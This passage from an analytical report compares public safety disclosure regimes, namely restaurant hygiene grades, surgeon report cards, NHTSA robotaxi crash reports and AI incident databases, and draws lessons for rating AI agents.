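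Insurers can help catch renamed companies because they lose money if they mistake an old, dangerous company for a new one. FreightWaves' *Data helping insurers, government crack down on chameleon trucking companies* notes that an owner who restarts under a new name has to get new insurance. If the insurer asks who previously owned and drove the trucks, it can find the connection to the old company before the new one starts work. GAO's score didn't include the insurer.

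An AI agent's operator can create a new identifier for it almost for free. The corresponding links for an agent would be its legal owner, the account that receives its payments, any insurer, and the underlying model. As with trucks, many unrelated operators may use the same model, so a match on the model would need support from one of the other links.

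## Restaurant grades and surgeon report cards: how consumers and the rated respond

Congress hid trucking companies' safety rankings because they could mislead customers. Los Angeles County took the opposite approach in 1998 by putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows. New York and Pennsylvania had published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients a few years earlier. These policies were meant to help people choose restaurants and surgeons. Both kinds of rating changed behaviour, though surgeons seem to have responded partly by avoiding very sick patients.

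### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card with the result of their latest inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing their score instead of a letter.

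Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the result at the door. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied what happened to inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. Each of the county's 88 self-governing cities could decide whether and when to make display compulsory. In cities that hadn't yet done so, inspectors still issued the cards, but restaurants did not have to display them.

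Average inspection scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by late 1998. Much of that increase came from two changes in how inspectors counted points. After allowing for these, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points and voluntary cards by 3.25. This is the weakest of their comparisons because every restaurant inspected after January 1998 got a card, leaving no ungraded inspections for comparison.

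The revenue comparison is better because inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first graded inspection could serve as a comparison group. Jin and Leslie used tax records for individual restaurants and found that changes in hygiene had no effect on revenue before the cards. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

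Where displaying grade cards was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners had heard the cards were compulsory, so they assumed a restaurant without one hadn't been inspected yet. Restaurants with poor grades could therefore hide them without losing much business.

The most famous result was a drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 while rising by 3.2% in the rest of California. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later found that officials and commentators had cited this result in 61% of the debates they identified about adopting restaurant grades.

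### Why a reanalysis found no health effect

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reproduced the 20% result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and showed why it was unreliable. They had set out to run a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle and noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect.

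They first looked at a longer period. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Records going back further showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, peaking around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling when the grade cards arrived, and it fell just as fast in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants:

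| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no similar decline. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the cards.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to places where the policy didn't change. They pretended that the rest of Southern California had introduced grade cards in 1998. Using the original model, they estimated that these imaginary cards had reduced admissions by 24% to 27%, the same range as for the real cards in Los Angeles.

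There was also a mistake in the model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison group, since clean kitchens shouldn't affect them. But their model assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one was falling and the other rising. These are the changes after January 1998, in logarithms (−0.19 is a fall of about 17%):

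| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The correct calculation compares each illness with the same illness elsewhere:

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01, or almost nothing.

The original model instead compared both Los Angeles figures with a single average for the other counties, (−0.19 + 0.09) / 2 = −0.05:

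(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27, an apparent fall of about 24%.

The choice of comparison area matters more than this mistake. When Ho and colleagues corrected the model but kept all of California as the comparison, compulsory cards still appeared to reduce admissions by 18%. When they also counted campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, the earlier trends in Los Angeles and the rest of the state became more alike, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

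Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accept that admissions for foodborne illness did not fall significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that such a spillover should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually. But admissions fell by similar amounts across a region of 55,000 square miles, starting years before the cards, which makes the outbreak a much more likely explanation.

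The cards may still have affected health. In Ho and colleagues' corrected comparison with Southern California, the standard error implies a range from roughly an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. A worthwhile benefit, such as a 10% fall, could easily have gone undetected.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital data had been Jin and Leslie's main evidence that restaurants had become cleaner and inspectors hadn't simply become more generous.

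### Lenient and inconsistent inspectors

There were signs from the start that inspectors were grading generously. Los Angeles scores formed a smooth curve before the grade cards, but afterwards they spiked sharply at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant would otherwise have scored 88 or 89, though some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90. Once grades were published, a single point was worth thousands of dollars to the owner, and the inspector had to deliver a lower grade in person.

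In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places. In San Diego, which had graded restaurants since 1947, nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. New York City's grades varied more, but a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its cleanliness later. Ho suspects that inspectors applied the city's scoring rules differently from one another because the rules were complicated. New York's inspectors also spent more time settling disputed grades at fairly safe restaurants and less time at the most dangerous ones.

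An inspector's schedule can affect a restaurant's score. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, researchers found that inspectors cite about 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. They also cite slightly more violations at a restaurant if the previous one they inspected did badly.

The effect of New York's grades on health is also disputed. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year faster there than in the rest of the state. But the city had also changed its fines, training and inspection frequency. In a separate comparison, infections fell 8.8% a year in the city and 7.5% in the surrounding counties, which didn't have grades. Firestone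 and Hedberg point out that many people from those counties eat in the city. That explanation for the counties' decline is more believable for commuters to Manhattan than for people living 120 miles from Los Angeles, but a regional cause, as in California, would produce the same pattern.

### Why a sign in the window gets read

The evidence that people notice the grades is stronger. In a survey that Firestone and Hedberg cite, 81% of adults in New York City had seen the letter grades after 18 months, and 88% of those, or about 71% of all adults, said they considered them when choosing where to eat. People may exaggerate how careful they are, but probably far fewer would look up an inspection report before dinner, just as many investors don't know that BrokerCheck exists.

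To see how much this can matter to the owner of a dirty restaurant, suppose 1,000 people are thinking of eating there, each would spend $20, and one in ten of those who learn about its bad grade goes elsewhere.

- If 71% read the grade in the window, the restaurant loses 71 customers and $1,420.
- If 5% look it up in an online file, the restaurant loses 5 customers and $100.

If a proper clean costs $500, only the sign in the window makes it worth paying for. The information is identical in both cases.

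*Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), a study of the review website Yelp, supports the same point. When Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. The researchers then added a warning only to the pages of the worst restaurants, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that got a warning were also less likely to get a second one. The study measured intentions rather than meals eaten, but people responded to a clearer presentation of a score that was already on the page. A warning beside the button that installs an AI agent would probably reach more buyers than the same facts in a separate database.

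A single letter grade works best when everyone wants the same thing, as diners do when they want to avoid food poisoning. In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie warns that a grade for health insurers would be harder to interpret, because some customers want low prices and others want the best care at any price. Leslie also expects insurers to work towards whatever the grade measures, even if it measures the wrong things.

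### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Bypass surgery reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart, and very ill patients are more likely to die from it.

Surgeons can improve their figures by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. To tell these apart, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. They followed everyone who had a bypass and also everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons can turn down bypass patients but their report cards can hardly affect who has a heart attack.

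Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were by how much their hospital care had cost in the previous year. They then compared the trends in the two states with those elsewhere:

| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
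| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The average health of heart attack patients changed similarly in states with and without report cards. Bypass patients became noticeably healthier on average in the states that published them, even compared with those in neighbouring states. After controlling for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards had reduced the average illness of bypass patients by about 4% to 5% on this measure.

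A heart attack patient's overall chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, but the extra operations all went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Use of angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, fell. Patients also waited longer for treatment.

One effect, probably a good one, was that very ill patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Bypass patients admitted to teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, while those admitted to other hospitals were much healthier than before.

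Overall, though, hospital spending rose and patients' health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients, at least in the short run. Their data end only a few years after publication began, and only two states published report cards, so another change in either state's heart care could have affected the results. But the findings fit a 1996 survey they cite, in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

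### How refusing hard cases improves a record

Suppose 100 people need a bypass. For 80 of them, the risk of dying from the operation is 1%. The other 20 are severely ill, and their risk of dying is 10% with the operation and 20% without it.

| | Surgeon operates on everyone | Surgeon refuses the severely ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 100 | 80 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 | 0.8 |
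| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths among those refused | 0 | 4 |
| Total expected deaths | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The surgeon's published death rate falls by nearly two-thirds, but two more people die. This would look like an improvement in a study that counted only patients who had surgery. An AI company could lower its incident rate in the same way, by turning away risky customers or tasks.

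Risk adjustment is meant to remove this temptation. A statistician uses facts such as age and other illnesses to predict how many of a surgeon's patients will probably die, then compares the actual number with the prediction. For the surgeon in the example, the prediction is 2.8 deaths if the surgeon operates on everyone and 0.8 if the surgeon refuses the severely ill. The actual number matches the prediction in both cases, so the surgeon gains nothing by refusing anyone.

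Risk adjustment works only if the statistician knows as much about the patients' risks as the surgeon. Suppose the 20 severely ill patients look the same in the records, but the surgeon can see that 10 have a 5% risk and 10 have a 15% risk. If the surgeon refuses only the second group, expected deaths fall to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The statistician, who thinks each remaining severe patient has a 10% risk, predicts 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. The surgeon's expected deaths are now 28% below the prediction, even though the surgeon is no more skilful.

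New York and Pennsylvania did adjust for risk, using more detailed clinical data than other states. Dranove and colleagues explain that a record may list diabetes, for example, without showing how severe or complicated it is. They also give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the adjustment were right on average. First, a poor surgeon may do almost as well as a good one on easy patients, and so can avoid being identified by treating only those. Second, each surgeon has few patients, so a couple of unlucky deaths can push a good surgeon to the bottom of the list, and a cautious surgeon may turn sick patients away to protect their reputation.

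Restaurants have less opportunity to do this. A kitchen's hygiene score doesn't depend on how healthy its customers are, so an owner can't raise it by turning away sick ones.

### What defenders say, and whether patients read the ratings

Defenders of the report cards can cite several earlier studies that found large improvements in New York's heart surgery. Some hospitals with poor ratings changed how they treated patients, and highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies looked only at people who had the operation, so some of the improvement could have come from choosing healthier patients. But they don't show that all of it did, and hospitals may have become better at surgery while surgeons also became more selective.

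Later research also seems to find mixed effects. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post, cites work by Chen and Meinecke that found that quality was better but surgeons were more selective about patients when report cards were public. It argues that surgeons have less reason to select patients when the results stay private. Private feedback might therefore harm the sickest patients less, but it would also be less useful for choosing a surgeon.

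It is less clear whether patients use the ratings. The gains in market share suggest that someone used them, but some surveys found that report cards had little effect on decisions. In a later study of nursing homes, which Ho and colleagues summarise, Werner and colleagues (2012) found that report cards led patients to choose better-rated homes, but that the effect was "minimal".

Surgeons have reason to worry about their ratings even if few patients read them, because many private insurers and large employers use published death rates when deciding which doctors and hospitals to include in their networks. A surgeon left out of a network can lose many patients at once, including those who have never heard of the report card.

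## Self-driving cars: crash reports that name the company

The US government's file on self-driving car crashes is the closest existing thing to an official public misconduct record for deployed AI systems. Companies must report by law, each entry names the company, and anyone can download the file. Unlike a surgeon's report card, which shows operations as well as deaths, the file lists crashes but not miles driven, so readers have to find the mileage elsewhere.

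An entry doesn't mean that the software did anything wrong. In many of these crashes, another driver ran into the self-driving car.

### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It binds only the carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators named in it, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

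The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. Driver assistance can steer and control the speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

| | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
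| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the claim. NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Complying takes fairly little time, since NHTSA estimates two hours per report.

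NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists what the public can see, including the company's name, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the road conditions, what the car hit and a written account of what happened. Codes link different reports of the same crash and different crashes of the same vehicle. Readers can therefore group the entries by company, model or individual car, much as Chan and colleagues propose for AI agents.

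Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and any part of the written account. Hiding the version is a serious loss because readers can't tell whether the software involved in the crash is still on the road.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to send NHTSA an update within ten days. Robotaxi companies also had to report any physical contact, however slight. The amendment gave companies more time to report and eliminated many trivial reports. Companies also no longer had to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed away. The consumer group Consumer Reports criticised this last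 change.

If another driver gently bumps into a robotaxi, the company now usually doesn't have to report it. NHTSA excluded these crashes because minor bumps rarely help its investigations. But a robotaxi that often brakes for no reason would cause this kind of crash, and the problem might not show up in the reports until someone got hurt.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending its permission to collect the reports. Commenters suggested adding mileage, near misses and independent checks of what companies say. In May NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, though it plans to make it a permanent regulation. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can ask a company for its mileage during an investigation. That meets the regulator's needs but doesn't help passengers choose between robotaxis.

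### California's separate reports

California began collecting crash reports long before the federal government did. Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars there have had to report any crash that causes an injury or any property damage, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

The state has also published "disengagement" reports, which show how many test miles each company drove and how often the software gave up control or a human took over. These reports include the mileage that the federal file lacks, but disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer of them than one that tests downtown. A company could also improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

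California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns that the reports were not meant for comparing companies, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that require more kinds of safety report, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable either.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

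Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems in some meetings, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

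On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

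In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. Teoh and colleagues write that the crash was enough to damage public confidence and shut the programme down. The crash clearly did great damage, but GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition.

The public crash reports probably contributed very little to California's response. In its first report, Cruise disclosed that a robotaxi had hit a pedestrian, but not that the car had dragged her. California was able to act because its officials could question the company, obtain the full video and suspend its permits.

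The duty to report mattered more than publication. It gave NHTSA and prosecutors a specific document in which Cruise had left out the most important fact. They could have punished Cruise in the same way if the report had been confidential.

Because the reports were public, outsiders could study Cruise afterwards. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of its reported crashes might have been serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police, compared with 18% to 19% at other companies. Either Cruise had worse crashes or it reported fewer trivial ones. Outsiders can't tell from the reports whether Cruise crashed more often, because the reports don't include how far its cars drove.

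Crash reports also miss misconduct that doesn't cause a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports. In October the agency began reviewing a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. The evidence listed in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) includes three video links but no crashes.

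### Why a crash count needs a mileage

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and company B reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles. A's list is four times as long, but the rates are

A: 40 / 20 = 2 crashes per million miles

B: 10 / 1 = 10 crashes per million miles.

B crashes five times as often as A. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If crashes happen independently, the 95% range for A's underlying rate is about 1.4 to 2.7 per million miles, and B's is about 4.8 to 18.4.

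B could still be as safe as A. Suppose B reports every scratch, while A reports only crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage. If 8 of B's 10 crashes were scratches, B has 2 comparable crashes in 1 million miles, the same rate as A. B might also drive only in a crowded city centre while A uses wide suburban roads. A fair comparison therefore needs the mileage, the same definition of a crash, and similar driving conditions. Buyers of software agents usually don't even have an equivalent of the mileage.

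### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Teoh and colleagues first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Robotaxi companies were reporting tiny scrapes, whereas human drivers don't tell the police about roughly half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the written account of each robotaxi crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes at all companies.

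Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

The "reasonable person" test is subjective, but mistakes in applying it probably can't explain the whole gap. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes that met the test (4.06 × 50), more than three times as many as Teoh and colleagues found. The two groups also didn't drive in identical conditions, because the human figures cover drivers at all hours in whole urban areas.

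IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is almost meaningless because Waymo's cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

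The definition of a crash can reverse the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts all of Waymo's federal reports in the same four cities over a different period, and puts the rate at 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles. That would make Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers, whose rate is 4.06. Waymo's rate may also be inflated, because the paper describes counting only driverless miles but doesn't mention excluding crashes during supervised tests.

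Waymo uses crash data to promote its safety record. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo claims an even larger advantage over human drivers for serious crashes. People are less likely to leave serious crashes unreported, so differences in reporting distort that comparison less. But Waymo has an interest in the result, and independent researchers also have to rely on the mileage it chooses to publish.

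A company that crashes often can avoid scrutiny by keeping its mileage secret, because nobody can then work out its crash rate from the federal file. Restaurants in Los Angeles could avoid scrutiny in a similar way when grade cards were voluntary.

### Other distortions in the federal data

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied which types of crash self-driving cars have instead of how often they crash. This didn't require mileage, so Jang could include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as it was hit from behind.

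The study also found several traps for anyone comparing companies:

- Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched for cars with no driver between 2021 and 2024 would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.
- Companies tow their own cars when the software can't resume driving, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car needed a tow, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash made reversing crashes look about ten times as large a share of serious crashes as they are for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash qualified.
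- About half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. An empty seat can't suffer an injury, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often serious crashes hurt someone. Fewer people really did get hurt, but that part of the benefit doesn't come from better driving.

Some carmakers receive data almost immediately after a car with driver assistance crashes, while others may not hear about the crash unless the owner tells them. NHTSA warns that a company with better monitoring may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. A public ranking based on these counts would penalise companies for monitoring their products well.

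The written accounts can mislead too, because the companies write them. Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the crashes from these accounts. Data on which parts of the cars touched showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang thinks the model followed the companies' framing. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as too minor for a police report, and the accounts of those 20 hadn't mentioned the airbag.

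Even so, a written account is much better than none. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, part of a private website that republishes the federal data, describes a robotaxi that hit a "fixed object" in Dallas in September 2026, with a minor injury and a hospital visit. From those details alone, readers might have imagined something much worse. According to the written account, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers said they had sought medical care.

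Redactions have mattered more for Tesla's driver assistance than for the early robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues found only two robotaxi crash accounts too incomplete to judge, and excluded those crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. The federal entries don't explain why the cars had stopped, because Tesla had the reasons redacted.

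Journalists can fill some of these gaps by matching entries to local news. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026), Lambert linked a federal entry to a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. The entry showed that driver assistance was on, which neighbours or police might not have known, but the details were again redacted. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that companies need to protect some technical secrets, but objects to hiding how a crash on a public road happened. If a company hides enough of its accounts, researchers can't apply the "reasonable person" test to its crashes.

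### What a clean record can prove

A company with no crashes may have safe cars, or its cars may not have driven far enough to crash. Similarly, an AI agent that completes 1,000 test runs without an incident may be safe, or 1,000 runs may be too few for an incident to occur.

If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

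(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A test of 1,000 clean runs therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly 0.3%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would cause 3,000 incidents in a million tasks. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 clean runs.

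Teoh and colleagues found no fatal robotaxi crashes in the federal data for 2021 to 2024. By the same arithmetic, the upper limit for Waymo's 50 million driverless miles is 3 / 50 million, or 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with an American average of a little over one. The absence of deaths therefore couldn't prove that Waymo's cars were safer than average, though they may well have been.

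The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one easy task 1,000 times gives little evidence of how an agent will handle a forged invoice. After any update to the model, the old runs are evidence about the new version only if the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

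## Public catalogues of AI incidents

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to the government, which publishes them. Companies that make chatbots or software agents rarely have to tell the public anything, so volunteers, researchers and one international organisation collect reports of failures themselves, mostly from the news. Some of their catalogues let readers look up a company by name, but the entries depend heavily on what journalists and security researchers chose to write about.

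### How three catalogues collect cases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, a free website where anyone can submit a news story, court filing or official notice. An editor decides whether the submission describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. It counts as a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

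One person does much of the work of adding incidents to the AI Incident Database. In July 2026, its contributor rankings listed 902 incidents added by the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and 93 by the next named contributor.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates its catalogue of AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD then uses language models to determine whether AI caused harm or could plausibly have done so, and to write the summary. It doesn't check the facts independently. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A reader could therefore find an accusation without the court ruling that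 disproved it.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human curators and accepts suggestions from the public. It covers both incidents and controversies, including events that could have caused harm but did not.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three catalogues in early September 2026. After duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to actual harm were removed, 9,001 incidents since 2016 remained. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD supplied the other 6,129.

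The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. It held 1,140 incidents in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By 21 September 2026, entry numbers on its front page went as high as 1,697, though the total may differ because editors merge duplicates.

### What a reader can look up

The AI Incident Database is the most useful of the three for checking a particular company or product. Each entry has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, whoever was harmed, and the system involved. If a law firm files a motion citing court cases that a chatbot invented, the firm is the deployer and the chatbot's maker is the developer. The firm, the maker, and the chatbot each have a page listing their incidents by role.

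These pages have gaps because editors don't have to go back and add the system to old entries, so a search by model can miss them. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a product may have changed completely between 2022 and 2026 while keeping its name. A company may have a long list of incidents only because it sells many products. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and OpenAI have the most incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data.

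AIAAIC also records the system and the sector. The OECD says its search filters include country, industry, severity and type of harm, but doesn't mention a filter for companies. These filters suit an official studying trends better than a firm choosing an agent.

The company involved is often unknown. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer for 1,706 (45%) of the 3,828 incidents in which someone used AI maliciously. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a separate list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used or may have used AI, identified the model in only 119 of 289 cases as of 17 November 2026.

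A catalogue can also count an event as an AI incident when AI may not have caused it. One OECD entry from late 2026 concerns an outage that disrupted governments and businesses worldwide. The company involved denied that AI had caused it. The monitor's language model noted the denial but still classified the outage as an AI incident, partly because it affected the company's AI services.

There is no settled way to count AI incidents, even when everyone agrees about the cause. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 10,000 people, a catalogue could reasonably list one incident or 10,000.

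### Which incidents get in

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters that an incident must pass to appear in a public catalogue. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible and disclose what happened. The catalogue's maintainers then have to find a report of it, and the report has to fit their definition of an incident. If half of the remaining incidents passed each filter, about 31 in every 1,000 would appear.

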